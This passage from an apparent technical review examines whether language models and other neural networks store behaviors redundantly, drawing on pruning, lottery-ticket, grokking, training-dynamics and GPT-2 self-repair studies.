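Removing the chosen heads slightly improved prediction of Wikipedia text but eliminated more than four-fifths of recall. Random removal also reduced recall, but it badly damaged the model, and a model that can barely predict text can't recite it. In both Pythia models, removing the chosen heads reduced recall more than removing random ones did. The heads the models didn't need for predicting Wikipedia text were therefore at least as important for recall as the average head.

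A head can thus be redundant only with respect to a particular behavior. "Redundant" also means only "unneeded" in this study, because the experiment didn't test whether the chosen heads were backups for the remaining ones or did nothing useful on Wikipedia text. The slight improvement in perplexity suggests that some of them were making the model's predictions worse.

The contrast between prediction and recall comes partly from the search, which protected prediction on Wikipedia text but not recall. A fairer comparison would also search for heads whose removal preserves recall of the memorized passages, then measure how much removing them harms prediction on ordinary text.

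Small margins don't easily explain the loss of recall, because memorized passages had almost four times the margin of other text before pruning. In the intact GPT-2-XL, the average margin between the top two tokens was 7.68 on memorized passages and 2.02 on other text. After the researchers removed the chosen heads, it fell to 3.86 on memorized passages and 1.76 on other text.

However, a single wrong token makes a whole passage count as lost, while perplexity averages over all tokens. If pruning left each token with an independent 95% chance of being right, only 19% of 32-token passages would be fully correct. This effect can't be the whole explanation, because it would make longer passages more likely to be lost, and GPT-2-XL kept 23% of its 50-token passages but only 6% of its 16-token ones. However, the longer passages also came with longer prompts.

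### The order in which abilities fail

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, compared recalling facts from training with using information in the prompt. They pruned four models with 13 to 33 billion parameters, from the OPT and LLaMA families, and recorded what share of the weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by 5% of its original value. The limit was 30% to 40% for questions that the models had to answer from memory, 50% to 60% when the prompt contained a text with the answer, and 70% when that text gave a made-up answer that the models had to use instead of the real one.

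The models could also lose 60% to 70% of their weights and still learn a new rule from the prompt. In these tests, the prompt gave 32 examples, each with four numbers and a label, and the model had to label a new set of numbers. Jin and colleagues made one task harder by using more numbers per example, and heavily pruned models could still learn the rule, so the result wasn't simply due to easy tasks.

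The same order appears in smaller OPT models that weren't pruned. Going from 30 to 13 billion parameters already reduced accuracy by more than 5% on questions answered from memory, while a model with 6.7 billion did about as well as the largest at finding answers in a text. The order therefore can't be entirely due to the pruning method.

Jin and colleagues suspect that the number of weights needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of facts, while one small mechanism can learn many kinds of rule from a prompt. If so, learning from the prompt survives pruning because it needs few weights, which pruning methods can find and keep. This is almost the opposite of having many pathways, since a single compact pathway could survive heavy pruning if the method identified its weights as important, but then fail when an experimenter ablated one of its heads.

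Task difficulty also seems to matter. Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, removed the smallest weights from language models and found that performance fell more on harder tasks. For example, with five worked examples in the prompt, the chat model Vicuna-7B could lose up to 14% of its weights without getting worse at multiple-choice questions, but not without examples. Pruning also did more harm when each question had four options than when it had two.

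The comparison by number of options can mislead, though, because Yin and colleagues divide the drop in accuracy by the starting accuracy, and guessing gives 50% with two options but 25% with four. A model that fell from 60% to guessing on two options would lose 17% of its score, while one that fell from 45% to guessing on four would lose 44%. The harder, four-option version would look more fragile even if pruning had completely destroyed the ability in both.

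Their evidence that small weights contain useful information is stronger. When they froze most of the small weights and trained the rest on a new task, performance hardly suffered. The models did worse when they set the small weights to zero and let them grow back during training, so the values from the original training must have mattered.

### Newer models

Experiments on more recent models also find that abilities fail at different sparsities, but they don't agree on a single order. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, pruned Qwen3-8B to 70% sparsity while continuing to train it. Its accuracy fell by about two-thirds on school math problems, from 87.6% to 28.1%, and by less than half on factual questions, from 25.9% to 14.4%. The pruned model still wrote fluent arithmetic but could leave out a step, and a solution with more steps gives a model more chances to fail.

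In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) removed whole heads and neurons from Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction following declined early, with its score falling from 0.74 to 0.41 at 30% sparsity. Knowledge and reasoning declined more gradually, and basic language modeling lasted longest.

But the order can depend on the calibration data. In another experiment, Salim and colleagues removed 10% of a Llama 3 model, using either math problems or text from books to decide which parts were important. Before pruning, the model solved 72.3% of the math problems in their test. Afterward it solved 70.8% with math calibration and 18.7% with book calibration. Its score for following instructions was about 0.70 either way. A well-learned skill can therefore collapse at low sparsity because the researchers didn't include it in the calibration data.

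The scoring method also affects what pruning preserves. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two methods on Llama 3 at 50% sparsity. One preserved more accuracy on math and multi-step questions, and the other on difficult science questions.

A pruned model can also fail a test while retaining the ability being tested. In Salim and colleagues' experiments, 27% of answers to math problems were repetitive or incoherent at 50% sparsity, up from 0.3% before pruning. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) reports that pruned reasoning models increasingly failed because they never stopped reasoning, in some cases after reaching the right answer. When they stopped, their answers were still mostly right. Math may look fragile in such tests because it depends on a separate ability to finish an answer.

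### Pathways, margins or small weights?

The experiment with calibration data is strong evidence that pruning methods target some behaviors more than others. Suppose removing one weight raises the loss by 5 points on one image in a thousand, and removing another raises it by 0.01 on every image. The average increases are 0.005 and 0.01, so a method based on average loss removes the first weight, even though a rare behavior may depend on it entirely. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) supports this account with its finding that recitation, arithmetic and fact recall use directions in the weights that have low curvature on average, and that removing those directions harms all three.

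Random pruning can test this explanation because it doesn't target any kind of weight. Models also failed earlier on rare diseases under random pruning, so targeting is probably not the only cause. The problem with average precision makes that result less certain. Jin and colleagues' results with smaller, unpruned models also suggest that targeting isn't the only cause for fact recall.

Margins probably explain part of the remaining difference. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) reports that pruning does less harm to groups that a classifier identifies accurately and that are generally far from its decision boundary, meaning that they have large margins. To test how much margins matter, researchers could prune at random and compare rare and common cases that had equal margins beforehand, which none of these studies did. If the gap disappeared, we could explain why rare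 behaviors fail without assuming that they have fewer pathways.

If the gap remained, it might still be because rare behaviors depend on longer chains, which random damage is more likely to break. To test whether rare behaviors have fewer pathways, researchers would have to go back to ablation. For a common disease and a rare one with equal margins, they would compare the damage from ablating components together with the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. The hypothesis predicts more backup for the common disease.

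## Do lottery tickets show that behaviors are stored redundantly?

In the best-known experiments on networks that still work after losing most of their weights, researchers trained the network again after removing the weights. Its later accuracy is therefore poor evidence that it originally held several copies of each behavior. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a large network with random starting weights contains a small subnetwork that can learn the task on its own, as quickly and accurately as the whole network. They called this subnetwork a winning ticket because its starting weights happen to suit the task.

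### Train, prune, rewind, retrain

Frankle and Carbin looked for winning tickets in image classifiers as follows:

1. Give the network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Prune the smallest of the trained weights.
4. Rewind the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
5. Train the surviving weights again, with the pruned ones fixed at zero.

They usually did this in rounds, removing up to about 20% of the remaining weights each time. The table lists the smallest subnetworks that still matched the full network's accuracy on new images.

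| Network and dataset | Weights in full network | Share left in smallest ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Lenet, MNIST | 266,000 | 3.6% |
| Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6, CIFAR-10 | 1.7 to 4.3 million | about 2% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 1.5% |
| 20-layer residual network, CIFAR-10 | 271,000 | 11.8% |

The starting weights mattered as well as the choice of connections. When Frankle and Carbin kept a Lenet ticket's connections but gave them new random weights, accuracy fell below the full network's once only about 21% of the weights were left. With the original starting weights, that didn't happen until only 2.9% were left.

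The method was less reliable in larger networks. VGG-19 and the residual network had winning tickets only when training began with small weight adjustments that gradually grew. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) found in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that, with standard training settings, the 20-layer residual network was 3.2 points less accurate than the full network when it was pruned to 16.8% of its weights and retrained from their initial values. Random subnetworks of the same size did just as well. On ImageNet, pruned versions of ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 were 2.4 points less accurate than the full networks.

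The pruned networks did match the full ones when Frankle and colleagues rewound them to a checkpoint from early in training instead of to the start. To explain this, they trained two copies of a network from the same point on differently ordered data and averaged the copies' weights. If the averaged network worked as well as the copies, the order of the data no longer affected which kind of solution training would reach. The full residual network reached this stage after 3% of training, and ResNet-50 after about 20%. Pruned networks matched the full ones only if they had reached it too. So in larger networks, a successful ticket starts from weights that already reflect some learning.

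### Room to learn or spare copies?

The full Lenet has room for about 27 tickets of the smallest size, but it doesn't necessarily hold 27 copies of its ability to read digits. Suppose a behavior needs 10 weights and a network has 1,000. Training might build one chain of 10 weights that produces the behavior and leave the other 990 idle, or it might build 100 such chains. Pruning either network to one chain, rewinding it and retraining it could produce a winning ticket with 1% of the weights. To tell the two networks apart, an experimenter would have to cut a working chain in each trained network and test the network without further training. The network with one chain would lose the behavior, while the network with 100 would keep it.

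A winning ticket shows that the full network had more weights than it needed to learn the task, but this doesn't establish that the trained network is causally redundant.

Frankle and Carbin also suggest that large networks are easier to train because they contain more subnetworks that could turn out to be winning tickets. These candidates exist before training, when none of them can do the task, so they aren't redundant copies of a learned behavior. Frankle and Carbin conjecture, but didn't test, that training then finds and trains one well-initialized subnetwork. If that were all training did, the result would be a single pathway surrounded by unused weights, which is nearly the opposite of what the redundancy hypothesis predicts.

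Retraining a ticket may not restore the same pathway. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, studied networks small enough that they could see which weights computed which feature. After retraining, a ticket often computed the same kind of feature with a different row of weights.

### Retraining BERT from its worst parts

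BERT is an older language model that researchers adapt to one task at a time with a short extra round of training called fine-tuning. Lottery-ticket experiments on BERT reset the weights to their values from before fine-tuning, which already encode a lot of knowledge about language.

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020) reports winning tickets at 40% to 90% sparsity, depending on the task. A sparser ticket doesn't show that BERT learned the task better, because a ticket only has to match the full network, which is easy when the full network has learned nothing useful. One of the two tasks with a ticket at 90% sparsity was WNLI, a test of what pronouns refer to. The full model scored 54.9% on it, below the 56% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

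In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) tested whether the parts of a model discarded by pruning can also learn. They fine-tuned BERT on nine language tasks and pruned it for as long as it kept at least 90% of its performance, calling what remained the "good" subnetwork. They built a "bad" subnetwork of the same size from the discarded parts, reset its weights to their pretrained values and fine-tuned it again.

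Prasanna and colleagues pruned whole attention heads and neuron blocks from BERT. The retrained bad subnetworks averaged 0.67 across the nine tasks, compared with 0.52 for a BERT of the same size with random starting weights. Random selections of heads and blocks mostly did about as well as the good subnetworks after retraining. The researchers conclude that most of BERT's weights are potentially useful for fine-tuning.

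That doesn't mean the bad subnetworks were backups in the fine-tuned model. A backup has to work without retraining, because retraining on thousands of labeled examples can build a new pathway. Before retraining, the good subnetworks performed comparably to the full model, but the bad ones didn't.

The scores on individual tasks fit this explanation. The MNLI task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it has 393,000 training examples. The bad subnetwork scored 80% on it, close to the 82% that *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* reports for the full model. The MRPC task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and it has about 4,000 examples. The bad subnetwork scored 67% on it, compared with 85% for the full model and 68% for always giving the most common answer. If the discarded parts had contained a finished copy of each skill,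 a small dataset should have been enough to recover it. However, the tasks also differ in difficulty, and the bad subnetwork did better on some other tasks with little data than it did on MRPC.

The good and bad subnetworks also overlapped. Most good subnetworks kept more than half of the model, so too little was discarded to build a bad one of equal size, and Prasanna and colleagues added randomly chosen parts of the good subnetwork to make up the difference. If the good subnetwork had 60% of the model, for example, a third of the bad one would come from the good one.

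One of their findings comes closer to showing redundancy. When they repeated the fine-tuning with different random seeds, different heads survived pruning, apparently because most heads had low importance scores and any of them could be removed with about equal success. But a low score alone doesn't show whether a head is a backup or idle.

### Many places to make the same change

Recent work on larger language models raises the same problem. Developers often improve a trained model with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) chose a random 1% of the weights in small Qwen models and let reinforcement learning change only those. They repeated this with 20 random selections, with almost no overlap between any two. Nearly all of them matched or exceeded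 ordinary training on math problems and a sorting task, although runs that trained so few weights collapsed more often. Performance fell sharply when they trained only 0.01% of the weights.

Adewuyi and colleagues call this extreme functional redundancy, but the experiment shows only that many different sets of weights can change the behavior. It doesn't show that any of these sets can produce the behavior alone, because the model still used the other 99% of the weights, which were frozen, for every answer.

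Suppose an answer's score is the sum of ten weights, and training needs to raise it by 1 point. Training could do this by changing any one of the ten. Once it has changed one, undoing that change removes the whole improvement. Likewise, returning the trained 1% of a Qwen model to its earlier values would restore the original model exactly. Adewuyi and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that each training step needs to move the model in only a few directions, and almost any large enough set of weights can do that.

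Ordinary reinforcement learning also seems to change few weights, even when it can change all of them. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after this training and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had stayed the same. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, only 6% to 15% of the weights had stayed the same. When they repeated the reinforcement learning but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got a nearly identical model. They note that a sparse change doesn't make the model itself sparse.

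Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Models often store weights in bfloat16, a compact format with only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives the example of a weight of 0.01, which has to move by about 0.00004 before its stored value changes. A typical training step moves it by only about 0.000003. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that about 0.6% of a 30-billion-parameter model's weights changed per step in bfloat16, but more than 99% changed in the more precise copy used for training.

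In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a more careful test for unchanged weights and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged. Most of this sparsity disappeared when they made each training step larger. They argue that rounding is only part of the cause, because the visible changes fell in similar places across different training runs. Still, the number of changed weights depends too much on number format and step size to indicate how many pathways support what the model learned.

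### Subnetworks of random networks

Avoiding retraining doesn't entirely solve the problem, because searching for a subnetwork can itself create the behavior. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* They kept the networks' weights at their random values and gave each weight a score. They used only the 30% of weights with the highest scores in each layer, and adjusted the scores to improve the network's answers.

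In a Wide ResNet-50 with 69 million random weights, this search found a subnetwork that classified 73.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly. A trained ResNet-34 with about as many weights as the subnetwork scores the same. The full random network can't classify pictures, so we wouldn't say it had learned to, let alone that it had stored the behavior redundantly.

The ability comes from the choice of weights. A network has so many possible subnetworks that some will work by chance, even if the chance for any given one is tiny. If each of $S$ subnetworks independently had a probability $q$ of working, the probability that none did would be

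$$(1-q)^S,$$

which approaches zero as $S$ grows. Real subnetworks overlap, so this is only a rough argument, but *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) describes a proof that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that approximates any target network.

The risk depends on how much freedom the search has. Specifying a choice of 30% of 69 million weights takes about 60 million bits, enough to encode a detailed solution. Specifying one of the two nearly disjoint circuits in GPT-2 small takes only about 7,000 bits. But the task there, picking between two names, is also far simpler, so researchers would still need the control with random weights suggested earlier.

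### Fewer neurons after grokking

One experiment avoids both problems by ranking a trained network's neurons by weight size and keeping those with the largest weights, with no retraining and almost no search. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, used this method to study grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalizes only much later. Their network had one layer of 1,000 neurons. Each input was a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the right answer was the product of the numbers at three fixed positions. The network had to learn those positions from 1,000 examples.

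At first the network got every training example right but did no better than chance on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new examples jumped to 100%. Merrill and colleagues measured the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that could reproduce all the network's predictions. This number fell by orders of magnitude at the jump, ending at 6 in three training runs and 8 in the other two. The weights of these few neurons had grown quickly, while the others had shrunk under weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

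Here the network performs the task better with far fewer neurons. This fits the earlier suggestion by Morcos and colleagues that memorizing uses more of a network, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that better learning creates more pathways.

Fewer neurons don't have to mean less redundancy, since six neurons could form three pathways of two neurons each, while 600 could form a single fragile computation. But these networks show little sign of a backup. Three numbers that are each 1 or −1 have eight possible combinations, and Merrill and colleagues suggest that the eight-neuron networks may use one neuron for each. If so, removing any neuron would make the network unable to classify one input in eight. The six-neuron solution they describe has no spare neurons either. The neurons outside the small group became worse at the task after the jump, so they weren't a backup pathway.

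Merrill and colleagues didn't compare single and joint ablations, and their task is tiny and has an exact solution. Grokking also doesn't always produce a sparse network. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers to do two or three kinds of arithmetic at once. The models generalized almost perfectly, but their solutions were spread across the weights, and pruning the smallest weights destroyed them. Even scaling all the weights up or down by 5% ruined performance. Xu does report a different kind of redundancy. When Xu deleted parts of the weight updates during training, models learning two tasks sometimes still learned to generalize. As with the random selections in Qwen, there was more than one way to learn the behavior, but the finished network was still easy to break.

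## Why would training build more than one pathway?

An intact model never loses a component while answering, so a spare pathway doesn't improve its accuracy. McGrath and colleagues remark that the Hydra effect therefore looks like a waste of parameters. Yet the IOI circuit seems to contain real backups, so either something in training favors spreading a behavior over several pathways, or the backups are a by-product of something else.

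The usual training method, gradient descent, changes each weight in proportion to how much a slight change in it would reduce the loss. For a choice between two answers, a standard loss is the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the right answer's lead over the wrong one. The gradient with respect to that lead has size

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}},$$

which is 0.5 when the answers are tied but only 0.0067 when the right answer leads by 5 points. A second pathway that begins to form at that stage gets about 1/75 of the push that the first one got at the start. Two pathways are therefore more likely to develop if they grow together.

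### Two copies of the same signal

Suppose a model receives the same signal through two identical inputs, and that each input equals 1 when the first answer is right and −1 when the second is. In a model with a single layer, the right answer's lead is the sum of the two weights, $m = w_1 + w_2$. A slight change in either weight has the same effect on the loss, so each training step of size $\eta$ adds the same amount to both:

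$$w_1 \leftarrow w_1 + \eta g, \qquad w_2 \leftarrow w_2 + \eta g.$$

The difference between the weights never changes. If they start at 0.01 and 0.001, they still differ by 0.009 when their sum reaches 2, at 1.0045 and 0.9955. Removing either input leaves a lead of about 1, and the model still answers correctly. Training has produced two working pathways without any reward for redundancy, although their contributions add and neither is a backup that stays inactive until the other is removed.

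Now let each pathway have two weights in a row, both equal to $a$, so that its strength is $w = a^2$. A change in one of these weights affects the output only after multiplication by the other, so the gradient for each is $g$ times $a$:

$$a \leftarrow a + \eta g a = a(1 + \eta g).$$

Each step multiplies the weights of both pathways by the same factor, which keeps their ratio constant. Pathways that start with strengths of 0.01 and 0.0001 stay at a ratio of 100 to 1, so when their strengths sum to 2, they are about 1.98 and 0.02. Removing the stronger pathway then leaves almost no lead.

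The scale of the starting weights matters as well as depth. Suppose the first weight in each two-layer pathway starts at 1, and the second weights start at 0.01 and 0.001. At first the second weights grow by almost equal amounts, as in the single-layer model, and the pathways end with strengths of about 1.01 and 0.99. Learning therefore tends to spread across pathways when they are shallow or start with large weights, and to concentrate when they are deep and start with small ones.

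### Races between pathways

Adding a third layer makes the concentration much stronger. The gradient for each weight is then $g$ times $a^2$, so a weight ten times larger gets an update a hundred times larger. Starting from the same strengths of 0.01 and 0.0001, the stronger pathway is about 11,000 times as strong as the weaker one by the time they sum to 2, because the weaker one has hardly grown.

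*Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2022) analyzes this competition in networks whose layers only multiply and add. Shallow pathways divided each feature (a pattern that links inputs to outputs in the training data) between them arbitrarily, while deep ones usually left it in a single pathway. Small random differences in the starting weights determined which one. In an infinitely wide network those differences vanish and the pathways share every feature equally, but real networks have a finite width. Simulations of networks with nonlinear layers also showed features concentrating in single pathways.

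Different features can end up in different pathways, so a network may use all of its pathways without having a backup for any feature. Each feature is fully learned by the end of training, whether one pathway or several carry it. This theory therefore predicts no general link between how well a network has learned a feature and how many pathways carry it.

In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) describe training as a race in which the weights that belong to the most pathways learn fastest. One of their networks had seven sources of input and seven sets of outputs, and they trained each source with four of the output sets. All 28 trained combinations passed through the same middle layer, while each input or output layer was used in only four. The middle layer's weights grew about 2.6 times as much as the other layers' weights, and the network also handled the combinations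 it had not been trained on. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) applies a similar analysis to ReLU networks, a common nonlinear design.

A bias toward shared routes is nearly the opposite of what the redundancy hypothesis requires. With shared routes, a skill would generalize well because many kinds of input use the same layer, but damage to that layer would affect all of them.

### When one feature starves another

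Different clues to the same answer also compete. Suppose a single-layer model has one input of size 2 and another of size 1, and both always indicate the right answer. Each training step adds twice as much to the larger input's weight, and the model then multiplies that weight by an input twice as large, so the larger input contributes four times as much. If training stops when the right answer leads by 5 points, the larger input contributes 4 points and the smaller contributes 1, whereas two equal inputs would contribute 2.5 each.

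*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for how a frequent feature slows the learning of rarer ones. In its main example, a network learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures altered so that brightness gave away the answer. The network relied on brightness and didn't properly learn features such as whiskers, even though they were still in the pictures.

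*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more exact definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two overlapping features of unequal strength in a simplified model of very wide networks. In one of its experiments, a network with 500 hidden neurons had to sort points on a plane into two classes. Shifting the points slightly made the classes separable by a straight line. The network then relied on horizontal position alone, although using vertical position as well would have put the boundary farther from the points.

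A penalty on large output scores brought back the neglected feature, because it stopped the dominant feature from raising those scores so high that little gradient remained. Longer training, weight decay and dropout did not bring it back.

If starvation were the main influence on redundancy, behaviors with one reliable clue that the model learns quickly would have the fewest alternative pathways, even though the model performs them confidently. That is the opposite of the hypothesis. But two pathways can carry the same clue, and starvation has much less effect if they learn it at the same speed.

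### What weight decay and large steps favor

Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, and its effect on redundancy depends on depth. The table compares putting a total strength of 2 in one pathway with splitting it evenly between two. It also gives the sharpness of each solution, which measures how steeply the squared-error loss curves around it.

| Weights in each pathway | Penalty: one pathway / even split | Sharpness: one pathway / even split |
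|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| 2 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 |
| 3 | 4.8 / 6 | 7.6 / 6 |

With a single layer, the weight decay penalty is lowest when both weights equal 1. With two layers, each weight is the square root of its pathway's strength, so the squared weights add up to twice the total strength, and the penalty is the same however the pathways divide it. With three layers, the penalty is lowest when one pathway has all the strength.

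In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) found redundancy in the last hidden layer of image classifiers, where this arithmetic makes it most likely. Only one layer of weights lies between those neurons and the output. The researchers took a CIFAR-10 network with 512 neurons in that layer and set all but about 100, chosen at random, to zero. Without retraining, the network still classified nearly all the training images correctly.

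These interchangeable groups formed only when the researchers used weight decay and trained until the network made no errors on its training images. This is some of the best evidence that ordinary training can build redundancy once a network has learned its task. But it applies to whole networks, and doesn't show that a network has more backup for the images it learned better. The groups also depend on the same earlier layers, so damage there could disable all of them.

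Large training steps can favor redundancy in deeper pathways. Near a solution with sharpness $\lambda$, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the error changes sign and grows with each step, so training can't settle there. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) showed that these oscillations move strength from the dominant pathway to the others, which lowers the sharpness. In simulations with two 20-layer pathways, small steps left a feature in one pathway, while larger steps spread it across both. The same happened in a small nonlinear network.

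This mechanism comes closest to predicting the hypothesis, because it affects strong features first. Suppose two three-layer pathways have to learn two features, one of strength 8 and one of strength 1. In a single pathway, the strong feature has a sharpness of 48 and the weak one a sharpness of 3. With a step size of 0.05, the sharpness limit is 40, so training would spread the strong feature over both pathways but could leave the weak one in a single pathway. A feature's strength is how much of the input-output relationship it accounts for, which is closer to exposure than to accuracy. Kim and Lee didn't test whether this happens in language models.

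### Where might self-repair come from?

Dropout directly favors redundancy. If it switches off each of the two identical inputs from the earlier example 10% of the time, the average loss is 0.184 when one weight is 2 and the other is 0, but 0.166 when both are 1. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might explain the backups in GPT-2 small, but it isn't necessary for backups, since McGrath and colleagues found them in a model trained without it. Dropout also applies to everything a network learns, including random labels, so it gives no reason to expect more backup for behaviors that generalize.

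McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would act like dropout. Each breakage would raise the loss most for behaviors that come up often, so this account predicts more backup for common behaviors. No direct evidence supports it yet, and a temporary failure might move a behavior to another component instead of duplicating it. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports that impairing one of two pathways early in training led the other to learn more of the feature, especially in deeper networks.

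Superposition may also explain why training builds more than one pathway. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, so a single component may affect many features slightly. Chen and colleagues use superposition to argue that many circuits can give the same answer. Their proof treats each connection's contribution as fixed, so it may explain why several circuits can do a task but not why a barely active head becomes more active after an ablation. The proof depends on the margin, so it would apply as much to a confident wrong answer as to a well-learned right one.

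Iterative inference, the idea that each layer refines the model's current prediction, best fits the IOI backups. Rushing and Nanda suggest that an early component signals that a task needs doing, and that the first head able to do it does so and signals that it is done. If an experimenter removes that head, the original signal remains and a later head can respond to it. Training doesn't have to reward the later head for being a backup, because the head can learn the skill from other inputs where it performs the task itself.

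Several observations support this account. Backup head 10.6 directs 29% of its attention to the right name even in intact GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues found that its direct contribution to the right name's lead rises from 0.07 to 0.21 points when the name movers are removed. Rushing and Nanda fed a GPT-2 Medium head's output back into its input at three times the normal strength. The head then contributed less, as expected if its output signals that the task is done, but other heads contributed more under the same treatment.

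Iterative inference predicts backup for skills that are useful for several heads to learn, which might include many common ones. Induction heads apparently lack self-repair, which is hard to reconcile with this prediction. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some tasks may be so basic that the model has dedicated heads for them, and that others may be too complex to repeat in several layers. If so, some of the best-learned behaviors would have the least backup.

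Layers can also respond to one another without providing backup. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven language model families, each layer partly reverses the previous layer's output. The cosine similarity between neighboring layers' outputs averaged about −0.2, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. Changing the strength of one layer's output made the next layer adjust its correction.

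The corrections fit the idea that layers refine a shared guess. But like reduced erasure, they could also make self-repair look like backup. They can't explain the IOI backups in GPT-2, since it is one of the two model families in which Patrawala and colleagues didn't find the effect.

Training seems to produce these corrections. They were absent from the language model OLMo 7B after 5% of its training, appeared by 21%, and then grew stronger despite weight decay. A rise in measured self-repair during training could therefore come from stronger corrections, even if the model gains no new pathways.

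## Does a behavior gain pathways as its training continues?

The most direct test of the hypothesis is to follow one model through training, because the architecture and the task stay the same while the amount of training changes. Several studies have done this, but they counted components, compared circuits or measured self-repair. None compared joint ablations with single ablations across checkpoints.

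### A hundred passes through one task

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 IOI sentences for up to 100 epochs (complete passes through the data). They searched for the circuit again at seven points, using the methods of Wang and colleagues. They also ran the original IOI circuit by itself in each fine-tuned model. The new circuit's margin minus the original circuit's margin is the contribution of the newly added components. The last column below divides that contribution by the new circuit's margin.

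| Epoch | Margin, full model | Circuit size (share of model) | Margin, new circuit alone | From added components | Share of circuit's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 1.92% | 6.22 | 1.20 | 19% |
| 3 | 11.56 | 1.95% | 11.50 | 2.20 | 19% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 1.98% | 15.26 | 1.48 | 10% |
| 15 | 16.77 | 2.08% | 16.73 | 0.91 | 5% |
| 25 | 19.47 | 2.25% | 19.45 | 0.37 | 1.9% |
| 50 | 22.87 | 2.41% | 22.75 | 0.35 | 1.5% |
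| 100 | 26.83 | 2.68% | 26.65 | 0.41 | 1.5% |

The margin was 3.55 before fine-tuning and grew more than sevenfold. Fine-tuning also added components to the circuit, but their contribution fell from 2.20 points to 0.41 between epochs 3 and 100, while the circuit's margin rose by about 15 points. Nearly all of that rise came from the original components getting stronger.

Some of the added components could still be backups. Chhabra and colleagues measured what these components contribute while the original circuit is working, when a silent backup would contribute almost nothing. The 1.5% at epoch 100 could therefore reflect components that barely matter or components that would matter a great deal if the name movers were missing. To find out, someone would have to ablate the name movers in the fine-tuned model, with and without the added components.

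Chhabra and colleagues also looked at other kinds of fine-tuning and found different margins in models with circuits of the same size. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on short stories mixed with the IOI sentences had a margin of 13.51, and one fine-tuned on Wikipedia text had a margin of 3.46, though both circuits took up 1.92% of the model.

Some of the original heads changed how they worked. Name mover 9.9 attended less to the repeated name and wrote the right name more strongly. Head 10.10, one of the labeled backups, had become an ordinary name mover by epoch 3, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8 points. The intact model therefore has one more head that copies the right name, but one fewer backup. The study didn't test how much further head 10.10 can raise its contribution when the other name movers are removed, so we can't tell whether the behavior became more redundant.

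The heads that push toward the wrong name got stronger too, which is surprising in a model that was being trained on the task. This makes self-repair harder to interpret, because the more strongly these heads push, the more points the model regains when they stop.

Chhabra and colleagues found that self-repair of head 9.9 increased steadily with fine-tuning, until an abrupt shift. They suggest that dropout and a growing number of backup heads might be responsible, though they call their investigation preliminary. But they measured self-repair in points. As with the Hydra effect, this measure can grow with the heads' contributions even if later heads restore the same fraction of what was lost. The same problem affects another of their experiments, in which ablating groups of the original heads changed the margin much more after fine-tuning than before.

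The experiment also started from a skill GPT-2 small already had, so it shows how further training affects an established behavior in one small model. Chhabra and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a second task, in which the model completes a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Three epochs of training on this task left the circuit much the same but roughly doubled the output of one of its main heads.

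### Reversing the behavior and bringing it back

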